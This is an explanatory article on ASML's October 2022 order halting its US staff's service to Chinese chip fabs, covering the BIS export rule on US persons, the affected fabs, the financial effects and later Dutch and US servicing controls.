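# ASML's October 2022 order to its US staff to stop servicing Chinese chip factories

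## What did ASML tell its US staff in October 2022?

In October 2022 the Dutch company ASML ordered its employees in the United States to stop serving customers in China until further notice. ASML dominates the market for lithography machines, which print chip patterns onto silicon wafers in chip factories, or fabs. It emailed the order within days of a new US export rule that restricted what "US persons" may do for the more advanced fabs in China. US persons include American citizens anywhere in the world and anyone in the United States, whatever their nationality. ASML called the order a precaution while it worked out which Chinese fabs the rule covered. The email leaked, and ASML then confirmed that it was genuine.

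### The machines and their upkeep

ASML sold 345 lithography systems in 2022, of two broad kinds. DUV machines print with deep ultraviolet light. EUV machines print finer lines with extreme ultraviolet light, which has a shorter wavelength (13.5 nanometers, against 193 in the most capable DUV machines). ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines, and its main competitors in DUV are Canon and Nikon. ASML's *Annual Report 2022* describes DUV as the workhorse of the industry because it still prints most of the layers in a chip.

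The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, work with a film of water between the lens and the wafer. A fab can use them to make fairly advanced chips by printing one layer in several passes, so a Chinese fab with only DUV equipment isn't necessarily limited to older chips. Some analysts suspect that the processor in Huawei's 2023 Mate 60 phone was made with a DUV machine, according to Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024).

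Chinese fabs could buy only DUV machines from ASML. The Dutch government had licensed the company to sell one EUV machine, worth $150 million, to a Chinese customer, which press reports identified as the chipmaker SMIC. From 2018 the Trump administration campaigned against the sale, according to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, to stop it, and in July 2019 White House officials gave Rutte an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. The license had expired unused on June 30, and the Dutch government did not renew it. The US had looked for a way to block the sale directly, but a Commerce Department audit found too little American content in the machine, according to one of Reuters' sources. The decision was therefore a Dutch one, made under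 American pressure, although Fortune credits US rules of 2019 with keeping EUV out of China. The restriction was still in place in June 2026, when ASML denied a US suggestion that an EUV machine had reached China, as DutchNews' *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (2026) reported.

Chipmakers rely on ASML's engineers long after buying a lithography machine, and in 2022 they relied on them more than usual at the start. To deliver machines faster, ASML was skipping some of the testing in its own factory and doing the final tests at the customer's fab, where formal acceptance also took place. Machines then need decades of maintenance, repairs and upgrades to keep up the output that the customer paid for. In its coverage of the order, eeNews Europe pointed out that fabs run around the clock, so a stopped machine immediately reduces production. Customers can do part of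 this work themselves or hire someone else, which ASML lists as a risk to its service revenue. But ASML also reports that engineers who can work on its systems are scarce and that it generally has to train them itself.

Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, told investors that maintaining the machines requires parts as well as people, and that some of the parts are American (*Earnings Call Transcript*, 2022). Service and upgrades brought in €1.5 billion of the company's €5.8 billion in net sales in the third quarter of 2022, according to ASML (2022).

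### The rule and the email

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, released the rule on Friday, October 7, 2022. It was an interim final rule, a type that takes effect before the agency collects public comments. According to that day's BIS press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the controls on chipmaking equipment took effect immediately, the restriction on US persons on October 12, and the controls on advanced computing chips and supercomputers on October 21.

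BIS drew the line between fabs by what they make. A fab in China is an advanced fab if its chips meet any one of three thresholds:

- logic chips, such as processors, with non-planar transistors at 16 or 14 nanometers or below
- DRAM, the working memory of a computer, at a half-pitch of 18 nanometers or less (half the distance between repeating lines on the chip)
- NAND, the memory that stores files, with 128 layers or more.

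From October 12 a US person needed a license to support the development or production of chips at such a fab.

ASML's email was circulating on social media that same Wednesday. The next day TechCentral carried a Bloomberg report on it. In the report, Monique Mols, ASML's head of corporate communications, confirmed that the email was genuine and said ASML had not meant it for outsiders. According to eeNews Europe, Yu Cao and David Kim of ASML's US management team had signed it. The *Washington Post* separately confirmed the email through an ASML spokesman, and the *South China Morning Post* through an unnamed source. The latter's article, *Tech war* (Pan, Cao and Qu), describes a memo to the US management team, while Bloomberg describes one from that team to the staff, which fits the two signatures.

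Cao and Kim wrote that, because of the new rule, ASML's US employees could no longer provide "certain services to advanced fabs in China". Their instruction to staff was much wider. Until further notice, staff were to refrain from "servicing, shipping or providing support to any customers in China", directly or indirectly, while ASML worked out which fabs the rule affected.

The two managers summarized the rule as covering some services to some Chinese fabs, but their order covered all services to all of them. A Chinese factory that makes simple chips for cars on a twenty-year-old process was subject to the order but not the rule. Wennink told investors a week later that ASML's business in China was mainly in mature nodes, meaning older generations of the manufacturing process. The order therefore probably affected more customers outside the rule than customers covered by it.

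The three verbs covered most of what a US employee could do for a customer. The ban on "shipping" would stop a spare part from leaving an American warehouse. "Indirectly" presumably covered an engineer in San Diego, where ASML has a factory, talking a colleague in Shanghai through a repair over the phone, though the published passages give no examples.

The order applied to staff in the United States whatever their nationality. The managers named US citizens, green card holders (permanent residents) and foreign nationals living in the country, so a Dutch engineer who lived in San Diego had to stop, while one in Veldhoven, where ASML has its headquarters, did not have to.

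Some of the coverage went further than the email. The *South China Morning Post* reported that ASML was rushing to pull American engineers out of Chinese chip operations, and eeNews Europe warned about how losing lithography engineers would affect the fabs. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the US toolmakers Lam Research and KLA did withdraw people from Chinese customers. In the published text of its email, ASML orders its US staff to stop servicing Chinese chip factories, but does not say how many of them were in Chinese fabs at the time or whether any had to leave.

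ASML published its first assessment of the rule with its quarterly results on October 19. It said the new restrictions did not change the rules for lithography equipment shipped from the Netherlands, and it expected little direct effect on its 2023 deliveries. Chinese fabs could therefore keep buying DUV machines from Veldhoven, even though ASML had told its US staff not to service them.

### Why the order covered every customer

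ASML never explained at length why it chose a blanket stop. Mols cited only "precautionary measures" to ensure full compliance during the assessment. Most of the remaining explanation can be inferred from the rule.

To comply, ASML had to know what each Chinese fab was making, which a supplier does not always know. On the October 19 call, a week after the restriction on US persons took effect, Credit Suisse analyst Adithya Metuku asked Wennink how easily the company could tell which node a customer used its machines for. Wennink answered that this was complex and gave the 18-nanometer threshold for DRAM as an example. Chipmakers' marketing names for their processes may not match the physical dimensions on the chip, and ASML was still asking the US government how to read the definition.

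A US person who did not know whether a fab in China made advanced chips needed a license to supply it with certain chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology, just as one who knew that it did, according to Berkeley Lab's *U.S. drops new export controls on the Chinese semiconductor, advanced computing*. Older controls on US persons from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) generally applied only to people who knew that they were contributing to a forbidden use, such as a missile program. In the preamble to the new rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS argued that China's policy of fusing its military and civilian industries had made such knowledge hard to obtain, so it required a license even where the US person could not determine the precise end use.

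ASML also had only five days, including a weekend, between the release of the rule and the start of the restriction on US persons. Nobody could determine with confidence in that time which Chinese customers were affected. If ASML stopped work at a mature fab that the restriction didn't cover, it would lose some service hours and goodwill that it could make up for later, but if its US staff serviced an advanced fab without a license, they would break US law.

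Lawyers told the *Washington Post* that Western firms commonly respond this way to new US restrictions, suspending exports broadly and resuming some of them once they have deciphered the text. Whalen, who reported this in *Western suppliers cut ties with Chinese chipmakers as U.S. curbs bite*, adds that the restriction on US persons was a novel step and seemed to be why some companies had suspended so much.

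The Commerce Department later issued guidance, which ASML did not yet have on October 12, that made it easier to tell which fabs were advanced. The guidance specified that servicing includes maintaining, repairing, overhauling and refurbishing. It also listed what a company should check before deciding that a fab is not advanced: public information, the machine's capability, proprietary market data and the customer's statements about end use. JD Supra, a site where law firms publish their analyses, carried a summary. A company that had made those checks on a mature fab had a basis for sending its American engineers back.

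### How long the order lasted, and Americans abroad

There is no public record of when or on what terms ASML narrowed the order. Mols had promised staff further instructions once the assessment was done, but if ASML sent them, they did not leak. BNN Bloomberg (2022) mentioned the order in its October 19 coverage of ASML's quarterly results but did not report any change to it.

Wennink's comments to investors that day show that the sorting was well under way. He could already estimate what share of ASML's order backlog came from Chinese fabs that met the thresholds, which required at least a provisional list of those fabs. He also said that ASML could ship most American spare parts to most of its mature-node customers in China without a US license. The email concerned staff rather than parts, but it also depended on knowing which fabs were advanced.

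The next evidence is in ASML's annual report, published in early 2023. ASML said there that it had recently updated its export control policies and procedures in connection with the October rule, and described the license requirement as applying to fabs in China that work on advanced nodes. Export Compliance Daily (2023) reported the update in February but gave no further detail. Most likely, ASML replaced the blanket stop during those four months with instructions that distinguished between customers. This is an inference from one general sentence about procedures, which is also consistent with a stop that lasted for most of the winter.

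Whether ASML gave the same order to its American employees outside the United States is just as unclear. The law firm Pillsbury noted that the rule applied to US citizens wherever they were, so an American working for ASML in Veldhoven or Shanghai came under it on October 12 too. The email was addressed to "ASML US employees", which Bloomberg took to mean employees in the United States. It listed citizens, green card holders and foreign nationals "who live in the US", but those last words may describe all three groups or only the third. ASML had good reason to give its Americans abroad the same order, since they faced the same legal risk. Whether it did, and whether their order also covered every customer in China, is not on public record.

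## How could a US rule bind the staff of a Dutch company?

US export law applied to ASML's work in China where it involved American goods or American people, both of which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulates under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Thea Kendler, then the bureau's assistant secretary for export administration, wrote in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022) that a foreign-owned fab in China needs a license to keep producing if it uses items subject to the EAR or if a US person is involved. The control on goods did not cover most of ASML's machines, but ASML gave its order to US staff in response to the control on people.

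### Goods: the machine and the spare part

An item is "subject to the EAR" if it is in the United States, is of US origin, contains enough controlled American content, or was made using certain American technology. Items include software and technical know-how as well as hardware. A US-origin item remains subject to the EAR after it leaves the country, so a part from San Diego is still covered after a year in a Dutch warehouse.

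The de minimis rule is the usual test of whether the EAR covers a machine built in the Netherlands. It compares the value of the machine's controlled American content (roughly, the parts that would need a license if sent to the same destination separately) with the value of the whole machine. The threshold for China was 25 percent, so a €60 million machine would be covered if it contained more than €15 million of such content.

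ASML's machines contain important American technology. The company bought Cymer, a light-source maker in San Diego, to speed up its work on EUV. But the Commerce Department had earlier audited an EUV machine and found too little American content to block its sale. ASML said in October 2022 that the new restrictions did not change the rules for lithography equipment from the Netherlands. A year later, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security cut the threshold for American content to zero for certain lithography machines.

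BIS could also have claimed jurisdiction over the machines because they rely on American technology. In the October rule, it used that power for advanced chips, supercomputers and 28 named Chinese organizations (Covington, 2022), but not for lithography machines in general. The equipment BIS added to its control list in that rule was for deposition, which lays thin films of material on the wafer.

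This calculation does not exempt American spare parts, because a part shipped to China on its own is an American product rather than a small share of a Dutch machine. From October 7, a new section of the EAR, § 744.23, required senders of every nationality to get a license to send any item subject to the EAR to a Chinese fab if they knew that the item would be used to develop or produce chips there and that the fab was advanced. Parts already on their way that day could continue without a license until November 7.

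Exporters can often send replacement parts under a standing exemption called a license exception. The Bureau of Industry and Security allowed no license exceptions for § 744.23. ASML therefore needed a US license to send an American replacement part to an advanced fab, even though it could sell the same fab a complete DUV machine from Veldhoven without one.

### People: from missiles to chip fabs

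The control on people grew out of much older rules on weapons of mass destruction. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the US government to control US persons' activities relating to foreign nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and military intelligence services, among other things. To carry this out, § 744.6(b) of the EAR forbids US persons to "support" such activities without a license, even when no American goods are involved. An American who repairs a German machine tool at a foreign missile plant can violate this rule.

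Chipmaking is not on that list, so BIS covered it through paragraph (c), which lets the agency "inform" US persons that they need a license for an activity because it could involve the forbidden kind of support. BIS can do this in a letter to a single company or in a notice to everyone in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. In October 2022 it used a notice to inform all US persons at once about work for Chinese fabs. Under this wording, it was enough that the work could contribute to a weapons program, and BIS did not have to show that a particular fab supplied one.

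BIS reasoned that advanced chips provide the computing power to model nuclear explosions and simulate missiles, and that China's fusion of civilian and military industry made it hard to trace how the chips were used. It cited two Chinese supercomputers, TianHe-1A and TianHe-2, which it believed were used in nuclear explosive activities. BIS also said that a Chinese military university had built them with American processors, so the two supercomputers support the link between advanced chips and weapons research but are little evidence about chips from Chinese fabs. BIS also stated that China was making advanced chips for weapons systems, but it did not name a fab.

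### What paragraph (c)(2) covers

The new text is paragraph (c)(2) of § 744.6. It requires a US person to get a license for any of three activities:

- shipping an item to a covered fab in China, which includes transmitting it or transferring it within the country
- facilitating such a shipment
- servicing an item that the fab uses to develop or produce chips.

All three concern items that are *not* subject to the EAR, because § 744.23 already covers shipments of items that are. Together, the two sections cover American goods no matter who handles them, as well as foreign goods when Americans handle them.

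How much the US person knows about the fab determines which items are covered. If the person knows that the fab is advanced, the license requirement applies to every item used in making chips there, however simple. If the person knows that the item will be used to make chips in China but not whether the fab is advanced, the requirement applies only to certain groups in the electronics category of the US control list: production equipment, materials, software and technology. Lithography machines belong to the first of these groups. The control list has an entry for the more capable production equipment and another that takes in most of the rest, so an old DUV machine is covered too. (A further set of clauses covers the newly listed deposition equipment at any fab, and hardly concerns ASML.)

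Under this paragraph, an American could service a lithography machine in a Chinese fab without a license only after establishing that the fab was not advanced. In its replies to public comments in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that it would consider what a company official should have known as well as what the official knew, and that deliberately avoiding information is itself a violation.

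No license exceptions were available for work at these fabs, and BIS reviewed applications with a presumption of denial, meaning it would refuse a license unless the applicant persuaded it otherwise. But it judged applications case by case for fabs in China whose owners had their headquarters in the United States or in an allied or partner country on either of two EAR lists, Country Groups A:5 and A:6. For these fabs, it considered the level of technology, the customers and the compliance plans. An American engineer therefore had a better chance of getting a license to work at a South Korean company's fab in China than at a Chinese company's fab making the same chips.

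BIS estimated that the new requirement for US persons would bring in five more license applications a year, compared with 1,600 for the new controls on advanced chips. The estimate cites only the clause on shipping to fabs known to be advanced, so BIS may not have counted servicing at all. It is also a poor guide to how many people the rule affected, because a company that expects a refusal can take its American engineers off the job without a license.

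### Which ASML employees were US persons?

The definition of a US person has three parts:

- US citizens, permanent residents and "protected individuals", such as refugees and people with asylum, wherever they are
- companies and other bodies organized under US law, including their foreign branches
- anyone who is in the United States.

ASML's Dutch parent company met none of these descriptions. The rule instead applied to some of its employees individually, and to any subsidiary set up under American law. BIS later explained that a company that is a US person has to review everything it does against the rule. In other companies, only the employees who are US persons have to comply, and they can do so by "simply excluding themselves" from the work. A Dutch engineer employed by an American subsidiary could therefore come under the rule through the employer, even on a trip to Shanghai.

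ASML had 39,086 full-time-equivalent employees worldwide in 2022, of whom 6,051 worked in sales and support. It had sites in twelve US states, several of which have large chip fabs, so many of the employees there presumably served American customers and had little to do with China. But ASML employed people of 143 nationalities, and some of its US citizens probably worked in Europe and Asia, where a count of staff in the United States would miss them.

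### One machine and four people

Suppose a DUV machine from Veldhoven breaks down in a Chinese-owned fab that counts as advanced because it makes 14-nanometer logic chips. The machine has too little American content to be subject to the EAR. Four people could help repair it. The table shows which of them need a US license, first for this fab and then for one whose technology level ASML has been unable to establish.

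| Who does the work | Advanced fab | Fab of unknown level |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch engineer from Veldhoven, using no American parts, software or technology | No license | No license |
| US citizen employed in Shanghai | License | License |
| Chinese national giving remote help from California | License | License |
| Dutch engineer fitting a US-made part | License for the part | License if the part is on the list of chipmaking items |

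The Dutch engineer from Veldhoven is not a US person and is working on a machine outside the EAR, so neither control applies, even though an American colleague would need a license for the same repair. ASML itself still had some reason for caution. When asked about supplying Chinese makers of chip equipment, BIS warned that foreign persons who did such business, or directed US persons to do it, could be added to the Entity List, its trade blacklist.

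The US citizen in Shanghai needs a license for the repair because the rule covers servicing by US citizens, even if the employer is a Chinese subsidiary of a Dutch company and no American goods cross a border.

The Chinese national in California is a US person while in the country. This employee could realistically guide a repair from a distance, because ASML describes "remote-control capabilities" as part of its support for field engineers. Doing so is very probably servicing, although the rule does not mention remote work. The control on goods may apply as well, because technical instructions or software sent from California are exports from the United States. If the employee moves back to China and has no green card, they are no longer a US person. But what they learned in California may still be subject to the EAR. BIS cautioned that anyone who acquires technology in the United States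 may need a license to pass it on to Chinese nationals.

The second Dutch engineer is as free as the first, but sending the part to the fab requires a license under § 744.23. ASML, as the sender, would normally have to apply for it. The engineer can't safely ignore the license requirement, however, because the EAR also forbids people to handle items they know were exported in violation of the rules.

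If the fab's level is unknown, only this last case changes. Even an ordinary American screw would need a license to go to an advanced fab, but not to a fab of unknown level, because the requirement then covers only listed chipmaking items. A component that an American supplier designed specially for lithography machines would probably be on the list.

If ASML establishes that the fab makes only older chips, all four people can do the repair without a license under either section. If a South Korean company owns the advanced fab, the same people still need licenses, but BIS drops the presumption of denial.

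### The guidance of October 28

The word "facilitating" worried companies because, read literally, it could cover almost anyone in an office, even an American accountant who invoiced a Chinese fab for a Dutch machine. On October 28, sixteen days after the restriction on US persons took effect, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained in its *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022) that the control applied to people who authorized a shipment, delivered it or serviced the item. It did not cover administrative or clerical work, such as arranging transport or preparing financial documents, unless there was evidence that the person knew of a violation.

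An American manager who approved a shipment still needed a license, while an American clerk who processed it did not. Law firms differed over how far the exemption went. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Publishes FAQs for Export Controls* (2022) describes it as covering support for projects that a non-US person had already approved. The guidance refers only to carrying out a decision to approve and does not specify the nationality of the person who made it. The cautious course for a company like ASML was to have a non-American outside the United States make the decision.

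ArentFox Schiff complained in *Just the Facts* that the exemption would have been good to know on October 7, or at least by October 12. It came after ASML's blanket stop, which barred even indirect support. The exemption could have let ASML return its American office staff to Chinese accounts, but it did not help the engineers, whose work was servicing.

In the guidance, BIS also explained how companies could decide which fabs the rule covered. Besides checking a fab's technology, they could ask BIS for an advisory opinion on that fab. BIS counted each building as a separate facility, so if a chipmaker ran a 14-nanometer line in one building and a 28-nanometer line in the next, the rule covered only the first building. If both lines were in the same building, the rule covered all of it. The rule did not cover sites that only packaged or tested finished chips.

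According to an analysis on JD Supra (2022), suppliers would probably find it difficult to learn which building their products went to. ASML could find out more easily than most because its engineers install and maintain its machines on site, but it was harder for the company to know what customers printed with them.

Several companies asked BIS to publish a list of advanced fabs, arguing that two suppliers could reach opposite conclusions about the same fab. BIS replied that it would name more companies on the Entity List over time, but that such a list would never be complete and suppliers would still have to check for themselves. It also said it regretted that companies might have stopped work that the rule did not restrict. ASML's order stopped some of this unrestricted work because it covered every customer in China.

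### The objection that no ally had done the same

The Netherlands and other US allies also have powers to control services and unlisted goods that could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. These powers go back to the decades-old Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative. One commenter on the October rule pointed out that, unlike BIS, no ally had used them to tell its own citizens that supporting advanced chipmaking in China could in itself amount to supporting such weapons.

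The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not dispute this. It said in October 2023 that it had revised the control to address the security concerns "without unduly undermining" the ability of US persons to work for companies from the United States and close allies. The revision addressed one problem with acting alone, that Americans had become a legal burden to foreign employers. But BIS did not explain why governments with similar powers and worries about weapons had reached a different conclusion about chips.

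BIS defended acting alone more fully when commenters criticized the rule in general. It said that US law prefers controls shared with other countries but allows the government to act first when national security is urgent, and that it was seeking agreement through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls. This argument supports the equipment controls better than the duty on US persons, because Kendler had promised in October 2022 to propose the new equipment controls to the Wassenaar countries the following year but announced no such proposal for the duty.

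## Which Chinese customers were affected, and how badly?

ASML's order stopped its US staff from serving any customer in China, but the US rule behind it covered only advanced fabs. ASML never said which fabs it considered advanced. Judging by what chipmakers were known to make in 2022, they probably included the newest lines of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, and the main plant of the memory maker YMTC. Some Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC fabs in China were also advanced enough to be covered, but the US government treated them more leniently. The Chinese-owned advanced fabs could still buy DUV machines from the Netherlands, but lost access to American engineers and spare parts. ASML estimated that advanced fabs had placed about 5 percent of its outstanding orders, or some €1.9 billion. It did not estimate the value of the servicing they lost.

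### Which fabs met the thresholds?

Under the rule, a fab was advanced if it made logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometers or less (or with non-planar transistors), NAND with at least 128 layers, or DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nanometers or less. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not say which fabs met these criteria. The rule listed 28 Chinese organizations, mostly supercomputing centers, universities and technology companies, but not SMIC, YMTC or the DRAM maker CXMT.

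The table below therefore rests on inference. It compares the thresholds with the chips that each company was publicly known to make in 2022.

| Owner and site | Known products in 2022 | Advanced fab? |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC, newest lines in Shanghai | Logic at 14 nanometers, some at 7 | Almost certainly |
| SMIC, older fabs | Logic at 28 nanometers and above | Probably not |
| YMTC, Wuhan | NAND with 128 layers | Almost certainly |
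| CXMT, Hefei | DRAM sold as 19-nanometer | Unclear |
| Samsung, Xi'an | NAND with 128 layers | Almost certainly |
| SK Hynix, Wuxi | DRAM below 18 nanometers | Almost certainly |
| TSMC, Nanjing | Logic at 16 and 28 nanometers | Yes, for the 16-nanometer line |

SMIC had been making 14-nanometer chips since 2019. Either the 14-nanometer process or the chips' FinFETs, transistors that stand up from the wafer like a fin, would have been enough to meet the logic threshold. In July 2022 analysts took apart a Bitcoin-mining chip and concluded that SMIC had made it on a 7-nanometer process. But most of SMIC's business was in older chips, and the fabs that made only those were outside the rule because BIS counted each building as a separate facility.

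YMTC's main product had 128 layers, the lowest number that BIS counted as advanced, so the company could have escaped the rule only by going back to an older generation of memory.

According to *ASML plans contingencies amid continued order boom* (2022), TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the US had set the threshold at a very high specification, used mainly for AI and supercomputing. His description fits the controls on finished chips better than the thresholds for fabs, which also covered 128-layer NAND, found in ordinary laptops, and 16-nanometer logic, which TSMC made at its own plant in Nanjing.

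### Why was DRAM hard to classify?

CXMT sold its memory as 19-nanometer DRAM, which would put it just outside the rule if the name matched the half-pitch on the chip.

American engineers could not serve a fab whose chip lines repeat every 36 nanometers, because its half-pitch of 18 nanometers counts as advanced. They could freely serve one whose lines repeat every 38 nanometers, which is a half-pitch of 19.

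A DRAM chip's half-pitch also depends on which lines one measures. The chip stores data in a grid, and in the usual layout the lines running one way are 1.5 times as far apart as those running the other way. One chip can therefore have a half-pitch of 18 nanometers in one direction and 27 in the other. The rule refers only to a "production" technology node of 18-nanometer half-pitch, without specifying which lines. This may be one reason ASML was still asking the US government how to interpret the rule a week after the restriction on US persons began. In December 2024 BIS replaced half-pitch with other measures, including the area of a memory cell.

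The uncertainty itself hurt CXMT, because US persons also needed a license to service lithography machines at a fab whose technology level was unknown. Until ASML settled the question, its American engineers had to treat CXMT much as they treated YMTC, even if the restrictions turned out not to apply to the fab.

### How did the foreign-owned fabs fare?

Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC had built large fabs in China, and applying the rule strictly would have hurt them and, with them, South Korea and Taiwan, both US partners. BIS had already promised to judge license applications for such fabs case by case. Within days it gave the three companies one-year authorizations to keep bringing in equipment.

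TSMC's waiver allowed it to import equipment to Nanjing for a year, according to a *South China Morning Post* story summarized in EMSNow's *ASML Tells Employees to Stop Servicing Chinese Customers; TSMC Gets One-Year Waiver*. The summary mentions only equipment, so it does not show whether ASML's American engineers could also work in the plant without their own license.

ASML's email made no exception for foreign-owned fabs, so it covered Samsung's plant in Xi'an as well as YMTC. The authorizations probably made the foreign-owned fabs among the easiest for ASML to release from the blanket stop, because the US government had already said that it wanted them to keep running. The date ASML released them is not public.

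### What did each customer lose?

The effect on a fab depended on whether it needed a new machine, a spare part or an engineer.

All of these fabs could still order new DUV machines from the Netherlands. An advanced fab might have trouble using one, though, because it also needs equipment from American companies to make a chip.

Suppliers needed a license to send American spare parts to Chinese-owned advanced fabs and could expect a refusal. This was a smaller change for SMIC than for YMTC, because the US had put SMIC on its Entity List in December 2020 and its suppliers already needed licenses for American goods. Mature fabs kept their access to most American parts.

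The only loss that ASML's order imposed on every customer was the labor of US persons. The law required this loss at an advanced fab regardless of the order. At a mature fab it resulted from ASML's caution, and should have ended once ASML had classified the fab.

A customer still installing a machine in October was worse off than one that needed only routine maintenance. Whalen reported that the order covered installation as well as servicing. Chief financial officer Roger Dassen told investors that installing a machine had taken 14 to 15 weeks at the start of 2022 and that ASML had since cut that by 10 to 14 days. He was answering a question about EUV machines, so DUV machines may take less time. Even so, some Chinese fabs probably had partly installed machines when the email went out. How much the order delayed them depends on how many of the installers were US persons, which ASML has not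 disclosed.

### What does ASML's 5 percent measure?

On October 19, 2022, Wennink told investors that the rule could indirectly affect around 5 percent of ASML's backlog, the machines customers had ordered but not yet received. The backlog was over €38 billion, so 5 percent was about €1.9 billion, or 9 percent of the €21.1 billion in sales that ASML expected for 2022.

Wennink called the effect indirect because it depended on other companies. A NAND fab needs deposition and etching machines as well as lithography machines. If American suppliers cannot deliver the deposition and etching machines, the fab has little use for another lithography machine and may postpone or cancel its order with ASML. To estimate the risk, ASML added up the orders from fabs in China that it believed met the thresholds.

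The €1.9 billion was therefore the value of orders at risk, not a forecast of lost sales. Demand exceeded what ASML could build, and Wennink said the company could sell elsewhere any machines it was unable to ship to advanced fabs in China. A Chinese fab that lost its place in the queue had no such alternative. Investors seem to have found the news reassuring, since ASML's shares rose more than 5 percent that day.

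When an analyst asked whether 5 percent was a conservative estimate, Wennink said it was hard to tell until the authorities clarified the rule. For example, a different reading of half-pitch could move all of CXMT's orders into or out of the total. Wennink was also asked how much of ASML's Chinese business came from multinationals such as Samsung and SK Hynix. He did not give a breakdown, so some of the €1.9 billion may have come from fabs that had already received US authorizations.

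The estimate does not include servicing. When Didier Scemama of Bank of America asked whether the rule would affect ASML's service business more than its machine sales, Wennink referred again to the 5 percent of the backlog. If advanced fabs in China also accounted for 5 percent of ASML's €1.5 billion in quarterly service and upgrade sales, that business was worth about €75 million a quarter. The true share was probably lower, because none of these fabs had EUV machines to service. ASML would also have lost only the part of that work that needed US persons or American parts.

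### How much did ASML sell in China?

Wennink put China at around 15 to 18 percent of ASML's sales in October 2022 and said that its share of the backlog should be about the same. If that spoken estimate is right and advanced Chinese fabs accounted for 5 percent of the backlog, they placed roughly 30 percent of Chinese orders. The other 70 percent would have come from fabs that the rule did not cover but ASML's order to its US staff did.

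ASML's business in China then grew. In October 2025, Christophe Fouquet, Wennink's successor, described it as very strong in 2024 and 2025 but expected a significant decline in 2026 (Taipei Times, 2025). China's share of ASML's sales of new systems fell from 36 percent in the last quarter of 2025 to 19 percent in the first quarter of 2026 (Quartz, 2026).

ASML expected China to provide about 20 percent of its total 2026 sales, including service. It gave this figure in July (Takshashila Institution, *ASML’s Blowout Quarter Is a Geopolitical Signal*, 2026) and again in October (Zhang, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, 2026). By then it was forecasting total sales of €44 billion to €45 billion (Xinhua, *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028*, 2026), so China's share would be about €9 billion.

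Using Wennink's range, ASML's sales to China in 2022 were between €3.2 billion and €3.8 billion, more than double the figure four years earlier, while their share of total sales hardly changed. ASML clearly did not lose the Chinese market because of the October 2022 order. These figures are weak evidence of how well it looked after the machines already in Chinese fabs, however, since most of its revenue comes from selling new ones.

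### Why were the American toolmakers hit harder?

Three American equipment companies, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, pulled employees out of China's top memory chipmaker, according to Bloomberg's *ASML Sees ‘Fairly Limited’ Impact From Latest US Curbs on China* (2022). The description fits YMTC. Applied Materials expected the restrictions to reduce its fourth-quarter 2022 sales by about $400 million.

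ASML's machines were mostly outside US jurisdiction, but these companies sold American machines, so they needed a license to ship a machine to an advanced fab, send parts for it or repair it. ASML could get around the restriction by sending non-American engineers, but these companies could not, because they were US persons themselves.

The type of equipment mattered too. 3D NAND makers stack thin films and etch deep holes through them, so adding layers mainly requires more deposition and etching. Applied Materials and Lam are leading suppliers of machines for both steps, while KLA makes inspection equipment. The deposition machines BIS had newly listed needed a license even for a mature fab.

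YMTC was probably hurt much more by the departure of American companies such as Lam than by the loss of ASML's American staff. YMTC could ask ASML for a Dutch or Chinese engineer, but Lam had no comparable way to keep serving it.

### What happened inside the fabs?

Martijn Rasser of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the *Washington Post* that the restriction on US persons would not just freeze China's abilities but lead to "a degradation over time". This is plausible because chipmaking machines drift out of adjustment and their parts wear out, so a fab that loses its suppliers' engineers should gradually produce fewer working chips.

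SMIC continued to make advanced chips after the order. In September 2023, eleven months later, analysts took apart Huawei's new Mate 60 Pro phone and identified its processor as a 7-nanometer chip made by SMIC. SMIC must have kept enough DUV machines running to supply a mass-market phone.

The phone is limited evidence of how losing US service staff affected SMIC. SMIC had made 7-nanometer chips before October 2022, so it did not have to develop the process without American help. It is also impossible to tell from a finished chip how many others SMIC threw away or how long its machines stood idle. Rasser was predicting the effect of losing US persons from all suppliers, while ASML could still send engineers who were not US persons to SMIC.

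The effect of ASML's order is hard to separate from the other events that affected these fabs that autumn. Three American suppliers withdrew their staff from YMTC at about the same time, and in December the US put YMTC on the Entity List. The chip industry was also entering a downturn. Wennink said on the October call that logic and memory customers were using their machines less. A late repair disrupts production less when a fab has machines to spare, so the downturn may have hidden some of the damage.

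The mature fabs would allow a cleaner test, because ASML's American staff stopped serving them even though the rule did not require it. One could compare the downtime of ASML's machines there after October 12 with that of Nikon and Canon machines in the same buildings. A difference would suggest that losing ASML's American staff mattered, provided that Nikon and Canon had not cut back their own service.

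## How did later Dutch and US controls deal with servicing?

The Netherlands began requiring licenses for ASML's best DUV machines in September 2023, but it did not order the company to stop repairing machines already in China. The US soon exempted ASML's American employees from most of the rule behind the 2022 order. In April 2024 it asked the Dutch government to end some of the servicing, but the Dutch never publicly agreed. By December 2026 Congress was close to passing the MATCH Act, which would require ASML to get US permission to service restricted machines in China, whatever the nationality of its engineers.

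The later controls all addressed a gap in the October 2022 rule. A Dutch engineer could still repair a DUV machine in an advanced fab, and ASML could still sell that fab another one. Washington tried to close the gap both by persuading the Dutch government to use Dutch law and by extending US jurisdiction to machines built in Veldhoven.

### The Dutch license requirement of 2023

American, Dutch and Japanese officials met in Washington in late January 2023 and reached an understanding on chipmaking equipment. The three governments published no text, so outsiders can judge the terms only from press reports and the rules that followed. Japan began requiring export licenses for 23 types of equipment that July.

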